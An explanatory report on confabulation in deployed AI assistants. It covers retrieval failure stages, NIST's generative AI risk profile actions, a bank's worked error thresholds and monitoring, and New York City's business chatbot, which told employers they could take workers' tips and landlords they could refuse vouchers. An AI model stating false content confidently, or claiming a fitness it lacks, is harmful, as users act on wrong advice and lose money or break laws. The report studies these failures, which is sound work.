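# Managing Confabulation Risk in Deployed Assistants: Abstention, Escalation and Incident Response

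## What confabulation is and how a deployed assistant produces it

Confabulation, which most people know as hallucination, is the production of false but confidently stated content by a generative AI model. It becomes a practical problem when an organisation uses a chatbot built on such a model to answer users' questions, for example in a shop's help chat or on a government website. The chatbot is called an assistant, and the organisation is its deployer, whether or not it built the underlying model. A deployer has to find false answers, decide when the assistant should give no answer (abstention) or pass the user to a person (escalation), and remedy any harm when someone has acted on a false answer.

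The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024, defines confabulation as occurring when systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content". The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same conversation. Departures from input matter for assistants because deployers usually supply the model with documents to answer from. If a document gives a deadline of 14 days and the model generates 60, that is a confabulation, whatever the training data contained. NIST adds that systems can confabulate citations or the reasoning that purports to justify an answer, and that either may lead people to trust the output more than they should.

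A NIST footnote records some commenters' objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to something that is not human, a habit NIST separately lists among the risks of generative AI. The objection has some force, but it also applies in part to "confabulation", which neurologists use for patients who fill gaps in memory with false recollections. Still, "confabulation" is the more accurate term because it suggests filling a gap with something plausible, while "hallucination" suggests faulty perception.

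### Why fluent text can be false

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but a stranger's birthday follows no such pattern. The model can still produce a well-formed sentence that gives a date, and the sentence will read just as fluently if the date is wrong.

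In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed that this training leads to errors even when the text itself contains none. They related generating text to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. A language model can do this task if the statements to which it gives high probability are counted as valid. They proved that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors, provided that its probabilities broadly match the training text and that there are many more wrong answers than right ones. When facts follow no pattern, the model can't sort them reliably, so it must also make errors when generating them. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get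 at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It should make few errors on country capitals, which appear many times in the text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. One shop's refund deadline is much more like this obscure fact than like a widely known one such as the capital of France.

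Later training reduces these errors without removing them, and a model can still answer falsely when its internal activity indicates that it doesn't know. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small open models and found that their internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and components in later layers pushed back, often too weakly to reverse it. This suggests that some false answers occur because the model fails to suppress its tendency to answer, though the finding may not hold for much larger models.

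### One question, six stages

Most deployers use retrieval rather than relying on what a model learned in training. Retrieval means looking up documents for each question and giving them to the model to answer from. The assistant also includes several other pieces of software, and any of them can fail.

Suppose a furniture shop gives customers 30 days from delivery to return an item for a refund, or 14 days if they bought it in a sale. This policy took effect in March, and the limit before then was 45 days. On the same page, the shop promises to pay refunds within 10 days of getting the item back. A customer asks the shop's assistant how long they have to return a lamp they bought in the spring sale. The right answer is 14 days.

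The question first goes through a scope check, which keeps the assistant to subjects it can handle. The check is a guardrail, meaning a check outside the main model that can block, replace or redirect a question or an answer. If it is too strict, it rejects the lamp question because the word "refund" resembles a request about somebody's account. If it is too loose, it lets through a question about the customer's legal rights over a faulty lamp, which none of the shop's pages cover, so every later stage lacks a relevant page to work from.

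Retrieval comes next. Software has already cut the shop's pages into short passages. It now searches for those closest to the question, often re-sorts them with a second model, and sends the top few on. If the cut fell between the heading "Sale items" and the line with the 14-day limit, the passage with the limit no longer mentions sales, and the search may miss it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) report this failure in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, in a system they built on a common industry pattern. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country".

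Failures of this sort are common. Leung and colleagues collected 832 wrong answers on one English test set, and their automatic classifier attributed 560 of them to the cutting, searching and sorting of passages, which happen before the main model generates an answer. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time, but the annotators attributed an even larger share of errors to those early stages, 284 of the 377 they confirmed.

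Then the model drafts an answer from the question and the passages. If the sale rule is missing, the draft should say that the answer isn't there. Often it contains a number instead, and having documents can make that more likely. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop was welcome, since the models also answered more questions correctly. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. Those models are two years old, but newer ones might do the same. As Kalai and colleagues point out, most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing still offers a better chance of scoring when the search finds no clear answer.

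An answer check compares the draft with the passages before the customer sees it, using fixed rules or another model. It should block a draft that gives a 60-day deadline if no passage mentions one. It will probably let through a 45-day deadline from last year's policy page if that page is among the passages, because it has no access to the shop's actual policy. It can also block a correct answer whose wording differs too much from its source.

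The reply then appears on screen with a link to its source. The link may lead to a general returns page that has nothing about sales. It may also lead to the right page, but that helps only the customers who open it. NIST warns of automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems, and a link beside a wrong answer could well increase it.

The last step is the handover, when a customer doubts the answer and wants to talk to a person. The assistant may offer no way to reach one, or staff may receive the customer without a record of the conversation, so the customer has to start again. The model may also confabulate again by generating a message confirming a handover that never happened.

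### Four errors that look alike

Nearly all of these errors look the same to the customer, who sees a polite sentence with a number of days in it. The deployer needs to know which kind of error produced the wrong number, since a fix for one kind may do nothing for another.

| Error | The customer reads | Where the number came from | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 60 days | No document at all | Check drafts against the passages; abstain when the search finds nothing useful |
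| Misread source | 10 days | The sentence about when the shop pays refunds | Cleaner passages; a check on meaning, since the number 10 really is in the source |
| Outdated source, faithfully repeated | 45 days | Last year's policy page, still in the search index | Remove or date old pages; make someone responsible for each page |
| Correct rule, exception missing | 30 days | The current policy without its line on sale items | Keep rule and exception in one passage; test with questions about exceptions |

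Invented facts seem to be the smaller part of the problem once an assistant has documents to work from, though they get most of the public attention. Among 832 wrong answers, Leung and colleagues counted 34 cases of fabricated content and 178 in which the model misused or misrepresented a passage it had. (Their classifier matched human labels for the type of error only 40.3% of the time, even less often than for the stage, so the gap is more reliable than the exact counts.) When they improved retrieval by changing how the software split documents and passing more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

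Errors from outdated documents are the ones an otherwise careful deployer is most likely to miss. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed. Among questions the models answered correctly without any documents, adding an outdated document made 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's wrong. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the models were explicitly told to follow the document. Deployers commonly give this instruction to prevent invented facts, but it makes errors from outdated documents more frequent. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so the obvious place to fix the problem is the document store.

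Leaving out an exception can make an answer wrong. For the customer with the sale lamp, "30 days" is wrong, and the mistake costs them the price of the lamp. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), an early list of such faults, described incomplete answers as "not incorrect", which is fair when a summary leaves out a detail but not in a case like this. Incomplete answers are not rare, either. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted the errors of an assistant for software documentation and found that 24% were incomplete answers, compared with 19% for retrieval misses and 4% for unsupported additions.

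All four answers count as confabulation under NIST's wording, because each confidently presents false content to the customer. NIST explains confabulation as a result of statistically predicting likely text. That explanation does not fit the 45-day answer well, because the model reproduced its source correctly and the shop had left the wrong page in place.

Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved documents support an answer's statements. The 60-day and 10-day answers are ungrounded. The 45-day answer is fully grounded but false, and the 30-day answer is grounded but incomplete. An answer can also be correct without full support from the documents. Joren and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient, sometimes from what the models had retained from training and sometimes by luck. A deployer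 who treats a groundedness score as a measure of truth will therefore accept some false answers and reject some correct ones.

### Measuring silence as well as answers

Evaluating an assistant takes more than counting false answers, because an assistant that abstained from every question would never confabulate. The answer rate is the share of questions an assistant answers instead of abstaining or handing them over. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Over-abstention is declining questions the assistant could have answered correctly.

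*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested a method for spotting fragile evidence on deliberately biased material, and its figures show how these move together. Per 100 questions, the system got about 53 right and 47 wrong when it answered everything. Withholding the 20 answers in which it had least confidence removed 17 false answers and 3 correct ones, leaving 50 right and 30 wrong, a selective accuracy of 62%. Withholding 50 removed another 19 false answers but also another 11 correct ones, leaving 39 right and 11 wrong, or 78%. Whether that second step was worthwhile depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer, a question that belongs with the rule for when to abstain.

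Abstention based on a confidence score works only if the score reflects how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so about 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence should be right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated assistant may still be wrong often, but the deployer can pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, a standard scorer that rated how relevant each document was to the question was not calibrated, and holding back its least confident answers barely improved accuracy.

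Deployers can organise these checks under the four risk management tasks in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the general framework that NIST is now revising. Mapping means establishing what the assistant is for, who will use it, and how a false answer could harm them. Measuring means testing the assistant before launch and regularly afterwards, and recording the risks that the tests cannot measure. Managing means deciding which risks to deal with first, and planning how to respond to an incident, recover from it and inform the people affected. Governing means setting the organisation's policies and risk tolerance, and giving particular people the responsibility, training and authority to carry out the work.

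## The US government's risk profile for generative AI

NIST's general framework covers every kind of AI and sets out the four tasks of governing, mapping, measuring and managing. NIST AI 600-1, published in July 2024, is the companion to that framework for generative AI and defines confabulation. NIST calls it a profile, meaning a version of the framework for one setting or technology. It describes twelve risks, including confabulation, loss of privacy and easier access to dangerous weapons, and suggests what organisations can do about them.

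Most of the volume consists of tables of suggested actions. Each table begins with an outcome from the general framework. For Measure 2.5, the outcome is that the organisation has shown its system to be valid and reliable. The actions are numbered below the outcome, so MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5. (The other prefixes are GV for Govern, MP for Map and MG for Manage.) NIST tags each action with the relevant risks. It doesn't expect every organisation to carry out all 212 actions. Some make sense only for a company that trains its own models.

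Nobody has to follow any of this, since NIST intends both the framework and the profile for voluntary use. The profile may still matter in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, a law firm's note to clients, suggests that organisations that adopt the practices may be able to rely on them as a defence against claims of negligence. That is plausible, but the firm cites no ruling in support. (Its count of "over 400" actions is also about twice the real number.)

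### Where the revision stands

NIST released the general framework in January 2023 and is now revising it, but has not announced a date for the new version. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is also adding to the existing framework, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. For now, deployers have the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile to work from.

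The instruction on misinformation need not affect confabulation, which has its own definition and tag. But misinformation falls under Information Integrity, another of the twelve risks, and several useful controls on false answers are tagged with that risk and not with Confabulation. Those controls are the most likely to change if the revision extends to the profile. NIST might also renumber the outcomes, which would change the action numbers, so a deployer that cites an action in its own policy should copy the action's text as well.

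For anyone searching for the new version, NIST has started to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". It updated its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), as recently as September 2026. The term is confusing because most people use it for AI far more capable than any human, while NIST's usage includes an ordinary shop chatbot.

### The eighteen actions on confabulation

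Eighteen of the 212 actions carry the Confabulation tag: three under Govern, ten under Measure, five under Manage and none under Map.

GV-1.3-002 is probably the most useful of the Govern actions. It has an organisation set minimum levels of performance in advance and check the system against them when deciding whether to release it. GV-4.1-001 is about improving how the organisation measures risk, and NIST names several techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output. Some need access to the model's internals, which a deployer renting a model usually lacks, but counterfactual prompts do not. The tester changes one detail of a question and checks whether the answer changes as it should. For example, if the furniture shop's customer had bought the lamp at full price, the answer should change from 14 days to 30. GV-5.1-002 is awkwardly worded but seems to mean telling users what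 they are dealing with before they start, especially where the risks are greater.

The emphasis on Measure fits NIST's view that the science of measuring AI is immature. Several of the ten actions apply while a deployer is choosing and testing a model. MS-2.3-001 is to consider a model's benchmark results before adding retrieval to it. MS-2.3-002 is to check claims about the model's abilities with sound methods, which in practice means not relying on the vendor's marketing material alone. MS-2.3-004 is to use a purpose-built test environment, such as NIST's Dioptra software. In MS-2.5-001, NIST warns against generalising from narrow or anecdotal tests, as a manager would by approving a launch on the basis of five trial questions.

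MS-2.5-003 calls for verifying the sources and citations in answers before and after launch. It is the only one of the eighteen that deals directly with the link under an answer. MS-2.13-001, which uses the terms "measurement error models" and "construct validity", calls for establishing that a metric measures what people take it to measure and estimating how far off it can be. A deployer who did this with a groundedness score would soon find answers that are grounded but false, like the shop's 45 days.

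The other Measure actions mostly concern the system in use. One is to evaluate it in realistic conditions, because controlled tests miss problems (MS-4.2-002). Others are to make sure the system can monitor its own output and recover from errors (MS-2.6-005), and to have a process for noticing new risks, including by asking outsiders (MS-3.2-001). MS-2.9-001 largely repeats the explanation techniques in GV-4.1-001.

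NIST's actions under Manage include monitoring the system after release, with confabulation named as something to look for (MG-4.1-002), and recording errors, near-misses and harm (MG-4.3-002). Recording near-misses is valuable because a false answer that a customer questioned is as informative about the assistant as one that cost somebody money. Another action is to find where the model fails by using active learning, in which software selects the cases where a person's judgement would be most informative (MG-4.1-004). MG-3.2-009 is to retire or retrain a model that performs outside its limits, but most deployers can't retrain a rented model, so they would have to switch to another. MG-2.2-009, on synthetic data, is an odd fit for confabulation, though a deployer could test the assistant with made-up customer questions to avoid exposing real ones.

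### What the tag leaves out

The strangest thing about the list is that no Map action has the Confabulation tag. Mapping is where an organisation works out how a false answer would harm its users, and Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each possible impact. A deployer who used the tags as intended and searched the tables for Confabulation would start measuring errors before deciding which ones matter. They would also miss MP-2.3-001, on comparing output with known correct answers, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking, because NIST tagged both as Information Integrity.

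Other controls that a deployer needs sit under still less obvious tags:

- GV-3.2-003, on deciding which kinds of question an application should refuse, has the tag Human-AI Configuration, NIST's term for how people and AI systems work together.
- MG-2.4-004, on setting and reviewing the criteria for shutting a system down, has Information Security.
- GV-4.3-002, on the minimum contents of an incident record, also has Information Security. NIST's suggested fields include a system identifier, a title, the reporter, the date, a description, the impact and the people affected.
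- GV-1.5-002, on reviewing the organisation's response after an incident, has both.

The incident record that the profile suggests would be adequate for a security breach, but a record of a false answer also needs the exact question and reply, the retrieved passages, and the versions of the model and documents in use at the time. Without these, staff can't tell whether the assistant invented a number or took it from an outdated page, so they can't choose the right repair. The software company Cursor had to find the cause and choose a repair when its support assistant invented an answer.

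MG-1.3-001, also tagged Information Security, mentions staged release, in which an organisation opens a system to a few users before opening it to everyone. The British government released its GOV.UK Chat assistant this way. Again, a deployer would not know from the tag that the action mentions staged release.

The profile's coverage of confabulation is patchy, partly because NIST built the actions around four topics that its public working group had taken up: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). The tables mention provenance often and abstention hardly at all. The stated outcome of Map 2.2 is that the organisation has documented the limits of what its system knows, which is where planning for abstention ought to begin, but the two actions NIST suggests there concern the system's data sources and its contact with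 outside networks. The profile therefore works best as a checklist read from end to end, rather than through the confabulation tag alone.

### Setting a threshold

The profile calls for setting minimum thresholds (GV-1.3-002) and acting when a model falls outside its limits (MG-3.2-009), but NIST proposes no error rate for either. A deployer whose assistant gets one answer in five wrong could set its limit at one in four and still follow the profile.

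NIST in effect replies that tolerances depend on use. It designed the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences. One wrong answer in a hundred may be tolerable for questions about parking charges but plainly isn't for questions about drug doses. A single figure would also mean little without a standard set of questions, since an assistant can score 99% on easy questions and 70% on the ones customers get stuck on.

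That reply justifies leaving out a universal number, but NIST could still have given deployers a method for finding their own, such as worked examples or an explanation of how many test questions it takes to support a claimed error rate. Without that, each deployer has to do the arithmetic alone, and many won't do it.

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer questions about its fees, such as the charge for using a card abroad. It expects the assistant to give 20,000 answers a month. A wrong fee costs the bank about $30 on average, including the refund and staff time, and the bank decides it can bear $6,000 a month. That allows 200 wrong answers a month, or 1% of the total.

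The bank tries the assistant on 1,000 questions and finds six wrong answers. This looks comfortable at 0.6%, but the trial might have been lucky. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, a trial of this size would still produce six or fewer errors about 13% of the time. The bank wants that chance below 5%, and works out that it can accept at most four errors. So the assistant fails. The team repairs some badly cut passages and runs a second trial with 1,000 new questions, because the old ones would mainly show that the known faults were gone. This time there are three errors. (If the team kept running trials until one succeeded, the 5% would no longer hold.)

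The bank then fills in its risk register, a list of risks with what it will do about each and who is responsible.

| | Wrong or incomplete fee | Old fee after a price change | Invented waiver or refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 in 1,000, or about 60 a month | Prices change twice a year; a missed page would make about 50 answers a day wrong | None in 1,000 trial answers, so probably under 60 a month |
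| Cost of error | $30 each, about $1,800 a month | $30 each, about $1,500 a day until someone notices | About $200 each, with a possible legal claim |
| Release threshold | At most 4 errors in 1,000 new questions | Correct answers on all 60 fees before each change takes effect | None in 3,000 attempts to provoke one |
| Monitoring sample | Staff check 300 random answers a week | Software asks about all 60 fees every morning | Staff read every answer containing "refund" or "waive" |
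| Owner | Head of customer service | Manager of the fee schedule | Head of complaints |
| Shutdown trigger | 4 or more errors in a weekly sample: assistant off | One old fee: no answers on that fee until the page is right | One confirmed promise: all refund questions go to staff |

The last column shows why finding no errors in a trial doesn't mean there are none. If a trial of 1,000 answers contains no errors of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of answers). On 20,000 answers that is 60 errors a month, and at $200 each the bank could lose $12,000, twice what it was willing to lose on wrong fees. The test therefore uses 3,000 attempts, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.1% if none of them produces an error. If testers push hard for a refund in every attempt, the rate among ordinary customers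 should be lower still, though the testers may not have thought of everything customers will try.

The morning questions about all 60 fees are regression tests, which are stored questions with known answers that software reruns to check whether past failures have returned. They suit errors caused by outdated pages because such an error affects everyone who asks about the fee, so one question is enough to find it. Detecting a rare, intermittent error takes a large sample.

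If the error rate stays at 0.3%, the weekly sample of 300 answers will contain four or more errors, enough to set off the trigger, in about one week in 75, so false alarms should be rare. If the rate jumps to 2%, the trigger will go off in about 85% of weeks. But at 1%, the limit the bank chose, it will go off in only about one week in three. The bank could lower the trigger and accept more false alarms, or check more answers. Checking 300 answers at two minutes each already takes ten hours a week.

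A minimum answer rate also belongs beside the register. The bank might require the assistant to answer at least 85% of the questions that the bank's pages cover. Without this minimum, a team under pressure could meet every threshold by making the assistant abstain more, and customers with simple questions would have to call the bank.

Naming owners can be difficult because, in many organisations, the team that runs the assistant doesn't control the web pages it draws on. Nobody is then responsible for an outdated fee until a customer complains. An owner also needs the authority to switch the assistant off without waiting for a meeting.

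*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes using the risk registers of individual systems to build an overall picture of an organisation's risks, so that senior leaders can weigh an assistant's errors against its other risks. A real American bank would also have to consider its regulator. The OCC, which regulates national banks at the federal level, issued its examiners a framework that covers customer service among other uses of AI and has components on risk classification, testing and performance monitoring (OCC, 2026).

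### Watching the assistant after release

The bank's weekly check depends on staff knowing the right answer and somebody acting when the count is too high. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) suggests that many organisations can't take either for granted.

The work came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people from companies, universities and other bodies in NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by the kind of monitoring and the difficulty involved. This is a good way to find out what practitioners struggle with, but it can't show how common each difficulty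 is or which monitoring methods catch the most errors. The workshop statements are also old for this field.

Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring. The last column applies them to the bank.

| Category | Question | For the fee assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many fees it gets right each week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Whether retrieval is running, and how long answers take |
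| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand the answer and open the linked page |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to trick it into promising a refund |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether answers include any wording the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether errors fall mainly on customers who are short of money |

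A false answer is first a functionality problem. Whether it does any damage depends more on human factors, since a customer who checks the linked page is not harmed. Human factors made up a larger share of the issues raised by workshop participants than of those in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected the subject.

Of the difficulties they list under functionality, the shortage of reliable reference answers is probably the most serious for confabulation. The bank avoids this problem because its fee schedule settles every dispute. An assistant that explains benefits or employment law has no such reference, and an expert may need half an hour to judge one reply. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct labels for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. A deployer in that position will check fewer answers and should admit that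 its estimate of the error rate is less precise as a result.

Participants also asked how to set a baseline, and how far performance should fall before anyone steps in. NIST left these numbers out of the profile, and less than a year later people at its own workshops were still looking for them. But Rao and colleagues also list as a separate barrier that monitoring depends on the particular use, which supports NIST's reply. One participant complained that teams had been unable to build shared tools because they calculate their metrics differently.

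Performance can also drift as the questions, the documents or the model change. A supplier may update a rented model without the deployer doing anything, so it makes sense to run regression tests on a schedule as well as after the deployer's own changes. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so one correct reply to a stored question is weak evidence, and it is safer to ask several times.

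Banks can't rely on users to report false answers. Rao and colleagues heard that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Confabulation makes this problem worse because the customer usually doesn't know that the answer is false. Someone who is told that a $35 fee doesn't apply to them will be delighted and might give the assistant five stars, then complain weeks later when the fee appears on their bank statement. The bank should therefore count fee disputes that mention the assistant, and should not use satisfaction scores to measure confabulation.

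Using more people to check answers is expensive, and human checkers can't always keep pace as an assistant gains users. The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. Participants were unsure how to combine human and model review. Given MS-2.13-001, a reasonable compromise is to let the model judge every answer and have staff recheck a random sample of its verdicts. The sample should include answers the model passed, because staff who check only flagged answers won't find the errors it misses.

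Keeping records of conversations also raises a privacy problem. A question about an overdraft can reveal a lot about a person's finances, so the bank has to decide who may read the weekly sample and how long to keep it.

An organisation may find a false answer and still not know what to do. Some participants said it was unclear what should happen after monitoring found an anomaly, and others asked who was responsible for fixing the problem. Public incident databases exist, but each has its own criteria, and participants complained that incident reporting depends heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own errors. The profile's definition of an AI incident, which NIST took from the OECD, covers harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities and the environment, but it is unclear whether a $35 fee would count as harm to property. A deployer would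 do better to treat any false answer that reached a user as an incident and grade its severity afterwards.

NIST is working on further guidance. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announces the resulting report. NIST's plans include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how responsibility is divided among a model's developer, the organisation that deploys it and its users.

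## New York City's business chatbot, 2023 to 2026

New York City put an AI assistant for business owners on its website in October 2023 and took it down in early February 2026. In between, journalists found it telling people they could do illegal things, the mayor defended it, and the city's auditors tested it. Enough is on record to judge most of the city's response to the errors.

The city announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023 in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023). The plan promised a framework for assessing AI tools and their risks, so the chatbot went live before the framework existed. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city said it would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding fines. The city described it as a pilot still in beta testing, but anyone could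 use it.

### The journalists' tests

Five months later, The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and published the results with THE CITY, a local non-profit newsroom. For *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, first published on 29 March 2024, reporters asked questions that a landlord or employer might ask and compared the answers with the law. They found errors, and found similar ones when they tried other languages. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then ran a separate test and got more wrong answers, including that a landlord could lock out a tenant.

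The reporters showed that the chatbot failed on basic questions, but they didn't draw a random sample or calculate an error rate, so their tests don't show how often it failed overall.

Three of the wrong answers are easy to check against official sources. The New York State Senate's *Section 196-D Gratuities* reproduces the state labour law on tips. The city explains the other two rules on its own website, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* and the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Best Practices for Housing Providers to Avoid Source of Income Discrimination* (2023).

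| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No. An employer may not demand, accept or keep any part of them, though some may count tips towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, because no city rule requires it | No, unless it has a machine that turns cash into a prepaid card. Phone, mail and internet sales are mostly exempt |
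| Must a landlord accept housing vouchers? | No | Yes, apart from two narrow exceptions where the owner or a relative lives in the building or the unit. A wilful violation can cost up to $250,000 |

The cash answer claimed there were "no regulations" on the subject, which an assistant can't establish from a limited set of pages. The chatbot's page described its source as information from the Department of Small Business Services, but the cash rule appears on another department's site, so the rule may never have been among the chatbot's documents. That is a guess, since neither Microsoft nor City Hall told Reuters what was causing the errors.

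The chatbot also gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, Allen reported in the Reuters article *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. The city's minimum had risen to $16 in 2024. Because $15 was correct when the chatbot launched, the most likely cause is an outdated source, though the model could also have learned the old figure in training.

### A real page and a wrong conclusion

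The chatbot cited a source for its answer about tips. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) quotes the whole reply, which begins with "Yes" and then cites the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. Employers must report the tips that employees declare, and employees who get $20 or more a month in tips must declare them all to the employer. From these rules, the reply concludes that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips", and it ends with a link to the page on tip reporting.

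The conclusion doesn't follow from the source, because a duty to report money doesn't give anyone a right to keep it. Employers, for example, must report wages but may not keep them.

The error is a misreading of a real page about tips, and it could get past quite a few checks. A guardrail that scored the reply sentence by sentence would pass the statements about reporting and fail only the conclusion, so a high average score could hide the one sentence that the employer would act on. NIST's action on verifying citations would catch this error only if the reviewer checked whether the page supports the conclusion, not just whether the link works.

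An employer who opened the link would have found nothing to contradict the chatbot. As Boing Boing noted, the page doesn't cover whether employers may take tips.

### Asking the same question again

At one point the chatbot told a reporter that landlords did have to accept vouchers. Ten of The Markup's staff then asked the same question, and it told all ten that landlords did not. When Quartz asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot correctly said yes. It gave Quartz much the same wrong answer about tips as it gave The Markup.

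Patrick Tyrrell, a tenants' lawyer, asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord won't make repairs, and got a firm no. The Markup asked the question twice in identical words and got two answers that differed sharply from the one Tyrrell received. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system by then, so this comparison is weaker than the comparison with the ten staff.

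Inconsistency like this makes it hard to find errors and to confirm that they have been fixed. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and one who asks ten times still has a 35% chance. Two landlords on the same street can also get opposite advice, and neither has any reason to suspect it.

### Disclaimers and a consent screen

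Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged on 2 April that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. The chatbot's page originally had a small note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024), the city changed the page to call the chatbot a beta product, tell visitors to double-check answers using the links, and warn them: "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice." The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

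A disclaimer doesn't change a chatbot's answers, so it can reduce harm only by changing what readers do with them. New York's chatbot gave readers little help in checking its answers. The Markup had found that they often came without links, and the link under the answer about tips was no use. Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of restaurants and bars, told Allen that having to go back to a lawyer to check an answer "defeats the purpose".

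Research gives little reason to expect more from warnings. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) brought wider attention to a June review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They compared 18 existing studies and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. By their count, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. As a result, when a warning fails, it's often unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

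Two of the experiments tested warnings much like New York's. Kıyak and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT, and some of them saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The notice didn't change how much they followed its advice. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on law-school admission questions and on estimating numbers from images. They tested a disclaimer that stayed on screen, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment. But people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions they grew more confident after choosing badly.

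A warning can affect users without doing what the deployer wants. If it makes a shop owner trust every answer a little less, the owner also benefits less from the correct ones.

Blanchard and colleagues found better results for cues that make answers easier to check or show people where to look. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, those people caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. New York could have warned users that the chatbot was unreliable on wages, tips and tenancies, but a deployer who knows that much would do better to stop the assistant answering those questions.

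None of this evidence comes from users of a city chatbot, and field studies of assistants run by organisations are rare, according to the review. A business owner facing a fine might check answers more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. But the city's name on the page could equally lead the owner to check less, particularly after an announcement that promised trusted information.

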